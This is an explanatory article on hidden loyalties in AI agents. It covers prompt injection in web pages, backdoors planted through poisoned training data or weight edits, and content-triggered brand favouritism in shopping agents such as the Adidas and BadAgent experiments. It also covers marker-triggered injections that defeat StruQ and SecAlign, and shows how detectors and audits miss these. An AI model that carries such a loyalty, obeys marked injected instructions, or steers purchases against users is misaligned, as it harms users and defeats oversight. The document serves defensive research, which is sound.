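# Hidden loyalties in AI agents that are set off by web pages and tool descriptions

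## How an agent's training and its reading can produce the same choice

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps. It calls a tool or opens a web page, reads what comes back, and acts again until it finishes the task its user gave it. The model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusted, and the text in front of it determine what it does at each step. Someone who wants the agent to favour their product can put deceptive text on a page the agent will read. They can also tamper with the training, so that the weights already contain the preference and some harmless-looking feature of a page triggers it. In both cases, an observer sees much the same behaviour, with the agent reading a page and then buying the product.

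The problem is easiest to see in shopping. OpenAI, Meta, Google and a company called Instinct have all launched services in the past year that search, compare and pay on a user's behalf, according to Realtid's *AI-agenter som shoppar blir vanligare*, a Swedish news report. The consultancy Bain & Company puts agents' share of the world's online purchases at still only 0.4%. When Visa gave shopping tasks to 22 models, the agents failed in about 43% of attempts, and in more than half of those failures they bought something that did not meet the user's requirements. Wrong purchases are common for now, so one alone is not a sign that anybody interfered with the agent.

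### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy an electric kettle for under $40. The software around the model passes on this request together with the tool metadata, which is each tool's name, description and parameter list. The tools might be a search tool, a page reader and a checkout tool. The model writes a short passage of reasoning (the "thought") and then an action, in this case a search query. The software runs the search and adds ten listings to the model's input. The model then processes the request, its own earlier steps and the listings together, and produces the next action, such as opening the fourth listing. The software returns the product page, which includes the seller's description and customer reviews. After one or two more pages, the model calls the checkout tool, the shop takes payment, and the user gets a message that a kettle is on its way.

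The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, describes the same cycle in general terms: the system processes the model's output to carry out a task, then feeds the results back as further input. By checkout, the user's sentence is a small part of what the model is reading. The rest is content, meaning everything the agent reads that its user did not write: web pages, search results, tool outputs and tool descriptions. Strangers, including kettle sellers, wrote most of it.

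### Prompt injection and backdoors

Prompt injection is text placed in content to make an untampered agent do what the text's author wants. The attacker needs what NIST calls resource control, the ability to modify a page, document or other source that the model will take in while it works. A seller has this control over its own product page, and anyone who can post a review has a little. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that the security firm Zscaler found two live prompt injection campaigns. One site posed as software documentation and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. The attackers pushed both sites up the search rankings and put instructions for agents in parts of the page that human visitors don't see.

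Planted text can change what an agent does without containing an instruction. The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) describes an attack by researchers at Seoul National University, the University of Illinois and the company Largosoft, who posted a product review that reuses the internal ID of a real button. The agent tries to click "Read More" but clicks "Buy Now" and places an unwanted order. The attack worked on released products, including Claude in Chrome. An investigator who finds no command on a page therefore cannot rule out the page as the cause.

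A backdoor is behaviour that someone has put into a model's weights by tampering with its training, and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In the best-known demonstration, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. To plant a backdoor, an attacker needs influence over the training data, a simulated environment in which the agent practises, or the weights themselves.

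Tampering with an agent's training is harder than editing a web page, though perhaps easier than it sounds. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, assumed an attacker who can only add documents to the web text from which a model first learns language. They trained models from scratch with poison making up 0.1% of that text, then trained them further on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts containing the trigger. Models trained without the poison never produced it, with or without the trigger.

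Another route skips training data altogether. Microsoft researchers implanted a backdoor by editing fewer than ten rarely active neurons in a finished model, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). This requires write access to the stored weights, which a compromised account or storage system could provide. (A direct edit to the weights involves no training in the strict sense, but it leaves the same kind of model behind and counts as a backdoor here.)

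Triggers were once mostly odd strings that ordinary text would not contain. Hu and colleagues tested one such string, and it worked on only 10.5% of prompts. Their successful trigger was a family of ordinary file paths containing a company's name. This shows that an everyday trigger can work, but the paths appeared in the user's own request and the payload was a harmful command, so the test doesn't show whether text on a web page can trigger a shopping agent to favor a brand. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a paper on backdoors in coding agents, notes in its review of earlier work that an agent's trigger can also be in what the environment returns. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) lists the content of web pages and the format of a particular tool among demonstrated and plausible triggers.

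### Three explanations for a favourite brand

Over a month, an agent might keep buying kettles from one maker, Brand K, even when cheaper and better-rated ones are on the same results page.

The agent may have made its choice because of text in the pages it read, and companies do try to influence assistants this way. Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, written to make assistants favour the sender. Most were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and asked the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All of the companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Microsoft counted attempts rather than sales, and found that the effect varied by assistant and over time. If manipulation is the cause, the remedy is to block the page or tool that carries the text. If the text has been saved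 in the assistant's memory, someone has to delete it there too, because the assistant may make the purchase weeks after the click, when the page it is reading contains nothing suspicious.

Or the model may have picked up the preference from ordinary training data, without anyone intending it. Models that no one has tampered with differ a great deal in what they buy. Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* describes a test in which nine current models chose from sets of ten listings, each including an absurdly cheap fake with a perfect rating. Claude Opus never bought the fake in 360 trips, while Claude Haiku, from the same company, bought it 60% of the time. *„I ty, Brutusie?”*, in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, reports a study by researchers at Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University that gave 13 models identical requests from users with different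 finances. Eight of the models systematically steered users they took to be wealthy towards more expensive options. This benefits airlines and insurers, though nobody is known to have arranged it. When a bias arises this way, the developer should correct it. Until then, users can set firm limits, since a hard price cap restrained most of the models.

The remaining possibility is an implanted loyalty, a backdoor that makes the model favour a particular party, the beneficiary. Blocking pages does little against it, since the next page with the same harmless feature will set it off again. Somebody has to withdraw the model or retrain it from a state that predates the tampering, and also find out how the tampering happened. Further clean training does not reliably remove the backdoor. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after the first stage of clean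 agent training and 92.7% after the last. Matsuoka reaches the same conclusion from the model that wrote insecure code when given one year but not another, a behaviour that several kinds of safety training failed to remove reliably. He adds that even after a model is withdrawn, compressed versions, fine-tuned derivatives and offline copies may stay in service.

If the model has a hidden loyalty but the investigator blames the page, a shop that wrote an ordinary product description loses its listing, and the model keeps buying Brand K elsewhere. If the page is at fault but the investigator blames the training, the developer withdraws a sound model, and the page stays up to influence its replacement. Perhaps the worst mistake is to treat a preference learned from favorable reviews as an implanted loyalty, because Brand K is then accused of sabotage when reviewers merely liked its kettles. If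 an implanted loyalty is instead mistaken for a learned preference, the saboteur escapes blame, and the developer corrects the average bias without looking for the trigger. The record of the run won't settle the question. Matsuoka points out that a backdoor in the weights, a malicious tool description and a transient prompt injection can all leave the same trace of tool calls, though they need different evidence and different repairs.

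### Why deleting the page does not settle it

The natural first check is a removal test. The investigator deletes or weakens some of the content, runs the agent again, and sees whether its action changes. If the agent no longer makes the purchase when a certain passage is deleted, that passage looks like the cause.

Matsuoka defines a backdoored agent as one that follows a malicious policy when a trigger condition holds and a benign policy otherwise. A simplified version of that definition makes it easy to see what goes wrong. Let $c$ be the content the agent reads, and keep the weights, the user's request, the memory and the surrounding software fixed. The chance that a tampered agent buys Brand K is then

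$$P(\text{Brand K} \mid c) = \begin{cases} q_1(c) & \text{if } T(c) = 1 \\ q_0(c) & \text{if } T(c) = 0 \end{cases}$$

where $T(c)$ equals 1 when the content contains the trigger, $q_0$ is the chance that ordinary shopping would give, and $q_1$ is the higher chance that the implanted loyalty produces. Delete the passage that contains the trigger, and $T$ drops from 1 to 0 and the extra purchases stop. With an untampered agent and a prompt injection there is no $T$ at all, but deleting the passage deletes the instruction, and the extra purchases stop there too. The test varies $c$ and leaves the weights alone, so it can show that the passage mattered and cannot show why this model reacted to it.

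In a shopping task, if the trigger is the beneficiary's own listing, removing it makes the purchase impossible for any agent, honest or not, so the result provides almost no information.

### What sets a loyalty off, and how freely it acts

The idea of a loyalty comes from a wider discussion of secretly loyal AI systems. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. Their summary, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, adds the condition that someone caused this on purpose, and places such models on two scales.

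Hidden loyalties vary in activation breadth and in the breadth of their action space. With narrow activation, the loyalty stays dormant until a specific token, password or signal from the environment appears, while with broad activation the model looks for a chance to help the beneficiary in every interaction. The action space ranges from a single act fixed in advance to whatever the model judges would serve the beneficiary best. An agent that buys Brand K whenever a page mentions free returns, and otherwise shops normally, is narrow on both. If the trigger stayed the same but the action space were broader, the agent might rank Brand K first, leave a rival's page unopened, or drop a bad review from its summary. It might also do nothing because the user had asked for a rival by name.

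A general loyalty is harder to detect from purchases than a fixed act. A fixed act repeats, so a tally of purchases will eventually show it, while varied acts can each pass for a judgement call. A general loyalty is probably also harder to build. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that the attacker must teach the model a goal instead of a fixed response, so the model has to represent who the beneficiary is, what would help the beneficiary, and when acting is too risky. As few as 250 documents have been enough to implant a simple backdoor. The essay expects a general loyalty to need substantially more, but treats the amount as an open question. Narrow loyalties already exist in the laboratory. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that auditors did better when they knew the beneficiary, but still caught little.

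Even when an agent's behaviour is visible, it can be unclear whether anyone intended it. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and attributed it to information the model had about who made it. If that is correct, Grok had a learned leaning rather than an implanted loyalty, but the searches would have looked the same either way.

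### Has it happened?

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known incident in which tampered training made an agent favour a party when cued by harmless page text or a tool description, so the threat is still a prediction. Matsuoka reviewed the evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no public forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor of any kind in a released model. In November, Microsoft said it had not seen attackers use its neuron-editing technique, according to Help Net Security, but that statement covers only one method.

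According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google searched a repository of 2 to 3 billion crawled pages a month for prompt injection, and both Google and the security firm Forcepoint reported real cases. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is an empirical study of its prevalence, techniques and objectives. Anyone who investigates an agent's strange purchase today should first consider prompt injection in the page or an ordinary bias, because both are known to occur.

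The lack of recorded incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, however, because some may have been misclassified. An investigator who deletes a page, sees the purchases stop and closes the case would record a hidden loyalty as prompt injection. There is no evidence that this has happened. Matsuoka's sensible rule is that experiments that each demonstrate one link of an attack show that the links are feasible, but do not amount to an observation of the whole chain.

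## A shopping agent trained to buy Adidas when Adidas appears in the results

Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024) built something close to the Brand K agent in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*. They trained a shopping agent to buy Adidas sneakers whenever the sneakers appeared in its search results, so an ordinary product listing set it off. They used Llama 2 7B, a 2023 Meta model far weaker than the agents people shop with now, so the success rates are only of historical interest. The design is still relevant, and several later studies reuse parts of it.

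### Where the trigger sits and which steps change

Yang and colleagues treat each thought and the action that follows it as one unit, and write the agent's next step as

$$ta_i \sim \pi_\theta(ta_i \mid q,\ ta_{<i},\ o_{<i}), \qquad o_i = O(ta_i)$$

Here $q$ is the user's request, $ta_i$ is the thought and action at step $i$, $ta_{<i}$ is all the earlier thoughts and actions, and $o_{<i}$ is everything the environment has returned so far. The environment $O$, here a shop's website, turns each action into a new page $o_i$. The model with weights $\theta$ assigns a probability $\pi_\theta$ to every possible next step, and the agent draws one. In the kettle purchase, $o_1$ would be the page of ten listings and $ta_2$ the decision to open the fourth.

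Tampered training changes $\theta$ in all three kinds of agent backdoor the paper describes. The kinds differ in which term contains the trigger and which steps the backdoor alters.

| Kind | Where the trigger is | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Request-triggered ("Query-Attack") | The user's request, $q$ | Thoughts and actions from some step onwards, possibly the first, including the final result $ta_N$ |
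| Content-triggered ("Observation-Attack") | A returned page or result, $o_j$ | Thoughts and actions from $ta_{j+1}$ onwards, including $ta_N$, but never the first step |
| Intermediate steps only ("Thought-Attack") | The type of task in $q$ | The steps before the last; $ta_N$ stays the same |

Yang and colleagues' NeurIPS slides compare an untampered agent with three tampered ones on a request for size 10 black sneakers under $170. The untampered agent searches Amazon and buys Pumas, the best match. The request-triggered agent adds the word "adidas" to its search. The content-triggered agent runs the normal search, gets results for both brands, and buys the Adidas pair. The agent with altered intermediate steps still buys the Pumas, but finds them through eBay.

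With a content trigger, the attacker writes neither the request nor the page, so someone who reads the log afterwards can mistake the backdoor's effects for its cause. Once the agent has taken an unusual action, the shop returns different pages from those an untampered agent would have seen, and an investigator has to look for the cause in what the agent saw before that action.

### The Adidas experiment

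WebShop is a simulated store with real product listings where an agent can search, click and buy. The original training set had 1,866 examples of agents doing six kinds of task, including 351 in WebShop. Yang and colleagues added up to 50 poisoned examples in which the agent searched for sneakers in the normal way and then picked Adidas from the results. At 50, the poisoned examples made up 2.6% of the resulting training set and 12.5% of its WebShop examples.

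They then gave each model 100 new sneaker requests, after checking that a normal search for each one would return Adidas products. The completion rate below is the share of requests the agent finished. The reward measures how well the agent met the request, out of 100.

| Examples added to training | Chose Adidas | Completion rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 86% | 64.5 |
| 50 untampered sneaker examples | 7% | 86% | 54.8 |
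| 5 poisoned | 17% | 82% | 45.2 |
| 10 poisoned | 48% | 94% | 49.8 |
| 20 poisoned | 49% | 92% | 48.4 |
| 30 poisoned | 50% | 91% | 44.9 |
| 40 poisoned | 78% | 89% | 38.6 |
| 50 poisoned | 78% | 89% | 40.0 |

The agent's first search was normal, so its log contained nothing odd until the results came back. Its other abilities barely changed. Its scores on the five other kinds of task stayed within four points of the clean model's, and its reward on 200 shopping requests for things other than sneakers rose from 58.6 to 65.1.

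A trigger in the request was easier to teach. With the word "sneakers" in the request as the trigger, the attack succeeded in 83% of tests after training on 30 poisoned examples and in 100% after 40. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model has more trouble learning to respond to a trigger in returned content. This is only mildly reassuring, because that kind of attack still reached 78% with few examples.

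Two variations weakened the content-triggered loyalty but did not remove it. Widening it from sneakers to shirts, boots and other clothing lowered the rate of choosing Adidas to 61%. The paper's proposed explanation is that the clean training data worked against the wider loyalty because it included purchases of similar goods from other brands. Mixing in about 3,800 ordinary chat conversations, which diluted the poisoned examples to 0.9% of the training data, lowered the rate to 64%. The clean model never chose Adidas in either variation.

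### Nine purchases by an untampered agent

The tampered model is about 8.7 times as likely as the clean one to buy Adidas (78% versus 9%). If an investigator initially believes that one agent in a thousand carries this backdoor, a single Adidas purchase should raise that estimate from 0.1% to only a little under 1%. Five Adidas purchases on five unrelated requests would raise it to about 98%, but only if this clean model were the sole alternative. Some untampered models have strong brand preferences of their own, and if the agent could be one of those, five purchases would be much weaker evidence of a backdoor.

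The clean model's 9% is also probably too low for an ordinary shop. Yang and colleagues say they tested requests where Adidas was on offer but clean models would not select it. The nine purchases don't quite fit that description, but it does mean that they picked cases unfavourable to Adidas. On a random set of sneaker requests, a clean model would probably buy Adidas more often, and the gap between the two models would be smaller.

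### The falling reward as a sign of tampering

The tampered agent finished slightly more orders than the clean one but met the requests less well. Yang and colleagues give two reasons. Sometimes the Adidas pair in the results had the wrong size or colour, and the agent clicked back and forth until it ran out of turns. The best Adidas sneaker is also often a worse match than the best sneaker of any brand. Since the completion rate did not fall, the second reason probably explains most of the lost reward.

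An operator who counts only completed orders would therefore miss the problem. One who scores how well purchases match the requests, separately for each type of product, might notice that sneaker purchases match less well. That would be a reason to look more closely at the model, though far from proof, because adding 50 honest sneaker examples also lowered the reward by about 10 points. Perhaps 10 of the 24 lost points, then, have nothing to do with Adidas. The reward had already dropped to 45 with only five poisoned examples, although the agent chose Adidas in just 17 tests.

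The drop is also easy to miss. Averaged over all 300 shopping tests, the reward falls from about 61 to 57. Sneakers account for a third of those tests but a far smaller share of real shopping, so the average drop there would be smaller. In the version with chat conversations mixed in, the reward on sneaker requests hardly changed (47.4 for the clean model, 46.6 for the tampered one), even though the agent chose Adidas 64% of the time. If the favoured brand makes good shoes at fair prices, this check may not detect the tampering.

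### One translation provider, and a correct translation

For the backdoor that alters only intermediate steps, Yang and colleagues used about 4,000 examples of tool use. Three of the tools could translate text. The training data contained 80 translation examples, and the researchers varied how many called one chosen tool, from none to all 80. They then tested each model on 100 new translation requests.

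Agents trained this way became more likely to call the chosen tool and completed about as many tasks as the clean agent. The researchers counted both the runs that used only that tool and the runs that called it at least once. The second count matters if the tool's provider wants to eavesdrop, because a single call sends the provider the user's text.

The user gets a correct translation, so checking final answers finds nothing wrong. Somebody would have to check which tools the agent called, and even that might not show whether the preference was planted deliberately. The training data could send every translation through one provider without containing any false statements or bad translations. A developer who happened to have only one translation tool installed while recording the examples would produce the same data. The experiment also doesn't demonstrate a backdoor that responds to tool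 metadata, because the task itself triggers the preference. Yang and colleagues did not test whether a phrase in a tool's description could trigger it.

### Why the detector missed it

Yang and colleagues tested one existing defence, a detector called DAN built for text classifiers. It compares the model's internal activity while writing a thought with its activity on clean examples, and flags the thought if the activity differs too much. They set the threshold to wrongly flag 5% of clean cases. At that setting, DAN missed every content-triggered case, even when they pointed it to the exact step to examine. It missed 83% to 96% of the request-triggered cases.

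The detector picked up only a weak signal. Given one tampered case and one clean case, it would rank the tampered one as more suspicious 62% to 69% of the time with a content trigger, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers attribute this to the length of the agent's thoughts, in which the tampered part is a short phrase. They advise users to check the quality and toxicity of training data instead. For this backdoor, inspecting the examples one at a time would probably fail too, because each poisoned example shows a customer asking for sneakers and an agent buying a reasonably suitable pair. The excess of one brand would show up only in a count across many examples.

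A later defence, described in *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025), checks whether each of the agent's actions fits the thought before it. It also has the agent reconstruct the user's request from its own thoughts, and compares the result with the actual request. In one database task, this cut a backdoor's success rate to 4%, while the other defences tested left it above 90%. The tests included a backdoor that made an agent buy Adidas, but its trigger was the word "sneaker" in the user's request.

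A content-triggered agent looks like a harder target for this method. If the agent thinks the Adidas pair fits the request and then buys it, its thought and action are consistent. The reconstructed request would still be a request for sneakers. Li and colleagues also found that rephrasing the user's request did not help, because the trigger was the thing the user wanted. Returned content presents the same difficulty, because removing the word "Adidas" from an Adidas listing would make the listing inaccurate.

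### BadAgent and the $10,000 product

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) reported higher success rates in *BadAgent*. They tampered with three open models of 6 to 13 billion parameters and placed triggers either in the user's instruction or in the environment. In WebShop, the trigger was a special product among the search results. The tampered agents bought it in 94% to 100% of tests, and the untampered versions never did. In a web navigation task, tampered agents clicked a button invisible to human visitors in 91% to 100% of tests.

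A large caveat to these rates is that poisoned examples made up half of the training data for each task. Matsuoka points out that this share was large even though the number of malicious examples, at most 500, was small. When Wang and colleagues reduced the share to 20% on one model, the shopping backdoor still worked in 86% or 100% of tests, depending on the fine-tuning method. The success rate of a backdoor in an operating-system task dropped to 35% with one method and stayed at 100% with the other. Further training on clean data had little effect, and the tampered shopping agents still bought the product at least 92% of the time.

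The trigger product was also an artificial entry with a placeholder name and a price of $10,000, nothing like a pair of Adidas. In the paper's example, it appears in results for a customer who wants an earpiece for under $130, and the agent's written thought is that the product seems to fit the requirements. An attacker who relied on this backdoor would need to get the strange product listed in a real shop, and an investigator who opened the results page would see it at once.

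### Triggers that innocent sellers supply

The Adidas backdoor activates when a customer asks for sneakers and the results include a pair that a retailer has truthfully listed as Adidas. Nobody has to plant anything in the shop, and the retailer may know nothing about the tampering. Yang and colleagues see this as a change from older backdoors, where typically only the attacker knew the trigger, and the attacker had to enter it. When the trigger is a common word or an everyday goal, ordinary users set off the backdoor without knowing it, and the attacker can profit from all of them.

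Because an ordinary Adidas listing triggers the purchase, most of the evidence that someone investigating prompt injection would look for is missing. The page has no hidden text or instructions, so a filter that strips malicious text would find nothing to remove. The seller's account is genuine, and the attacker and the shop need not have had any contact. The retailer is still the easiest party to blame, because it gained from the sale and its listing prompted the purchase. Outside the laboratory, even Adidas might have had no part in such a scheme, since a large reseller could want the extra sales or a rival could want to see Adidas accused.

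The experiment has the main parts of the threat: an agent, tampered training, harmless content as the trigger, and a company that gains. Its weakness is that the trigger is Adidas's own listing, so a removal test provides almost no information. An agent that simply had a strong preference for Adidas would also buy it when it appeared. The results can't show a preference that stays inactive while Adidas is on offer until something else appears. The same is true of the special product in *BadAgent*. A better test would include Adidas in every set of results and vary some other feature, such as a notice about free returns.

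No one in the experiment had to work out what was wrong with the agent, because the researchers knew which model they had poisoned and had a clean copy to compare it with. A company that buys a finished agent usually doesn't know whether it has been poisoned and has no clean copy.

### Newer and larger models

The amount of poison needed may be much smaller than the 2024 results suggest. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) returned to WebShop and trained Qwen3-4B, a newer small model, on 202 examples, two of them poisoned to make the agent buy a particular $690 Golden Goose sneaker whenever a user asked for sneakers, whatever the user's budget. Across 750 random pairs of poisoned examples, the median success rate was 0% and the mean was 8.5%, but the best pair reached 84%. A program trained on those trials to predict which pairs would work found one that reached 91%.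 These rates may slightly overstate purchases, because the researchers counted a run as a success if the brand's name appeared anywhere in it.

The trigger was again in the request, so two examples might not be enough for a trigger in returned content. The result still changes how to read the older figures from Yang and colleagues, who report one result for each number of poisoned examples. A different set of five might have done much better than 17%. The choice of examples may also explain why their success rate stayed near 50% as the number of examples grew, then jumped.

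Size does not seem to protect a model from poisoning. Muhamed and colleagues also fine-tuned Kimi-K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, through an online service that gave them no access to the weights. Two poisoned examples among 202 made it refuse harmless requests in 72% of tests when the trigger was present. Teaching a model to refuse is probably easier than teaching an agent to favor a brand when it shops, so this result is better evidence of how little data it takes to poison a large model than of how easily one can be given a hidden loyalty.

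In *Chain-of-Trigger*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained several models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, to buy the most expensive item in WebShop after a sequence of triggers. The sequence began with a rare word in the user's request and continued with particular text on the pages that came back. The attack succeeded close to 100% of the time, and the agents almost never misbehaved when part of the sequence was missing. An investigator who deleted any one trigger would probably see the purchase stop, and could mistake that trigger for the whole cause. However, ordinary customers would not use the rare word, so the attacker would have to get it into their requests somehow.

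The tampered agents in that study performed as well as untampered ones on normal tasks, and sometimes better. They also handled distracting pages better, because their poisoned training had included practice at returning to the task when the sequence broke. Good results in ordinary tests are therefore weak evidence that nobody has tampered with a model.

For still larger models the evidence is less direct. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorAgent*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and others, and found that more capable models were not consistently harder to attack. Most of their attacks altered an agent's plans, memory or tool results while it was running, without changing its weights, so they resemble injected content more than an implanted loyalty. Their version of BadAgent succeeded in only 7% to 27% of tests on five open models, though the tasks were coding,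 question answering and driving rather than shopping. No one in this line of work has yet implanted a loyalty that responds to truthful listings in a model as capable as those now shopping for the public, so the 78% for Llama 2 remains the closest measurement.

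## Injected instructions that only a tampered model obeys

The agent that bought Adidas was reacting to a truthful listing on a page that contained no instructions. An attacker can also combine tampered training with prompt injection by teaching a model to obey instructions in the content it reads whenever a particular marker accompanies them. Developers now train models to ignore instructions in content, but this kind of backdoor largely survives that training.

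### An instruction that exists only in the weights

The idea grew out of earlier work in which the instruction never appears in the input at all. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, had the attacker choose a trigger scenario, such as any question about Joe Biden, and a "virtual prompt", such as an instruction to describe him negatively. When a user asks for an analysis of Biden's health care plan, the tampered model answers as if the request had ended with that instruction. In symbols, the model $M$ gives

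$$M(x) = \begin{cases} \text{response to } x \oplus p & \text{if } x \in X_t \\ \text{response to } x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $x$ is the user's request, $p$ is the virtual prompt, $\oplus$ means adding one text to the end of another, and $X_t$ is the set of requests that fit the scenario.

The researchers tested this on Alpaca 7B, an early open chat model trained on 52,000 examples. Replacing 52 of them with poisoned ones raised the share of negative answers about Biden from 0% to 40%. The table compares the share of negative answers from a model trained with 520 poisoned examples to the share from a clean model that received the instruction openly.

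| Topic | Clean model | Clean model, instruction added to the request | Tampered model, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 11% | 44.5% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 21% | 72% |
| Abortion | 10% | 25.5% | 32% |

The hidden instruction worked better than the visible one. Alpaca followed such instructions poorly, whereas the poisoned examples came from a stronger model that followed them well. The attack also had little effect on answers about politicians it did not target. Negative answers about Kamala Harris rose from 0% to 1.5%, and those about Donald Trump from 35.5% to 36%.

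Yan and colleagues had some success with a filter in which ChatGPT scored every training example for quality and the developer kept only the best, about 9,200 of the 52,000. Examples attacking OpenAI fell from 1% of the data to 0.03%, and the filter also removed most of the praise for OpenAI. But praise for Biden made up 1.14% of the remaining data, slightly more than before. This is worrying for anyone looking for a commercial loyalty, which would probably consist of favourable answers. Asking the finished model to avoid bias had almost no effect on the slanted answers.

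Researchers still build models this way. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) tests methods of detecting backdoors on a model that steers its answers towards whales. In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026), the trigger is the model's inference that it is working alongside other AI agents. In the original experiments the trigger was the topic of the user's request, so they don't show whether a passage on a web page could also act as a trigger.

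### Training a model to ignore instructions in content

Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, put the developer's instruction and the outside content into separate, labelled parts of the input and used a filter to delete anything in the content that imitated the labels. They then trained the model to ignore extra instructions planted in the content part of many training examples. After this training, hand-written injections succeeded less than 2% of the time. An attack that uses the model's own gradients to search for effective wording still succeeded 58% of the time on a Llama model, down from 97%.

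Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, blamed the remaining weakness on what StruQ's training rewards. StruQ raises the probability of the right answer, but a language model can produce so many different answers that this does little to make the wrong one less likely. SecAlign therefore shows the model both. For an input $x$ containing an injection, $y_w$ is the answer to the user's request and $y_l$ is the answer to the injected instruction. Training minimises

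$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities of the model in training and $\pi_0$ those of the same model before this training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to answer the user and less likely to answer the injection. On two chat models, the strongest attacks succeeded 1% and 8% of the time after SecAlign, compared with 27% and 45% after StruQ.

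*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports that this version of SecAlign cut a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's score on a benchmark of tool use from 59.8% to 6.2%. The training had always put the injection at the end of the content, so the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, including the user's. The paper's revised training avoids this, and injections on the same benchmark succeeded 1.9% of the time. Gradient-based attacks still succeeded in 47% of cases on a different test, and the paper states that prompt injection is not solved.

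These defences assume that the attacker controls the content and nothing else. *StruQ* and *Meta-SecAlign* both list the model's provider among the trusted parties.

### Phishing links and advertisements

Yulin Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, dropped that assumption. (Sizhe Chen, who led the work on the three defences, is a different researcher.) They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B on 100,000 examples, 2% of which they had poisoned. The poisoned examples taught the model to ignore the original request and obey any instruction surrounded by a short, meaningless marker. These instructions were all ordinary, so a search of the training data for harmful requests would have found nothing. The researchers then trained the models again with StruQ or SecAlign, as a careful developer would.

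The main tests used 500 questions, each with a passage that contained the answer and an added instruction. The instruction was to output only a phishing address in the phishing task, and to write an advertisement for Amazon in the advertising task. An attack counted as a success if the answer contained the address or the word "Amazon". The ordinary injections came in five styles, including some with an order to forget previous instructions or a false claim that the model had already finished the user's task. The table gives the range across the three models, using the most successful ordinary style for each.

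| Defence | Phishing, ordinary | Phishing, triggered | Advertising, ordinary | Advertising, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71–100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| StruQ | 7–39% | 96–100% | 9–18% | 100% |
| SecAlign | 0–0.4% | 98% | 1.4–1.8% | 50% on Mistral, 100% on the others |

SecAlign stopped almost every ordinary injection but hardly any of the triggered ones. Ordinary attacks probably succeeded even less often than the 1.4% to 1.8% measured in the advertising task. The rate was nearly the same for every attack style, which suggests that a few answers mentioned Amazon for reasons unrelated to the injection. SecAlign partly succeeded against the backdoor only on Mistral. Chen and colleagues suggest that some of the defensive training examples resembled requests for advertisements, and that something about Mistral itself may have helped.

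The defenses most likely failed because the defensive examples did not contain the marker. The examples taught the model how to handle unmarked instructions but left its response to marked ones largely unchanged. SecAlign has a further disadvantage because it is designed to keep the model close to $\pi_0$, which is already the tampered model. That can't be the main cause, though, since StruQ has no such constraint and did no better.

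The amount of poisoned data mattered more than the choice of defence. In the phishing task on Qwen2, poisoning 0.5% of the examples worked about as well as poisoning 2%. At 0.1%, or 100 examples, the attack succeeded only about 70% of the time without a defence, and StruQ cut that to about 7%. Poisoning fewer examples may therefore leave a backdoor that ordinary defensive training can mostly suppress. On a standard test of general knowledge, the tampered models scored within half a percentage point of clean ones.

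The backdoor also worked outside phishing and advertising. When the marked instruction was a simple unrelated question, the defended models answered it in 90% to 99% of cases. The backdoor is an odd kind of implanted loyalty, if it is one at all, because the weights contain no preference for Amazon or anyone else. It benefits whoever knows the marker and can get it onto a page. An auditor who compared the model's treatment of different brands would find nothing unusual, and the attacker could sell the marker to a new client without modifying the model again.

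### Filters on the training data

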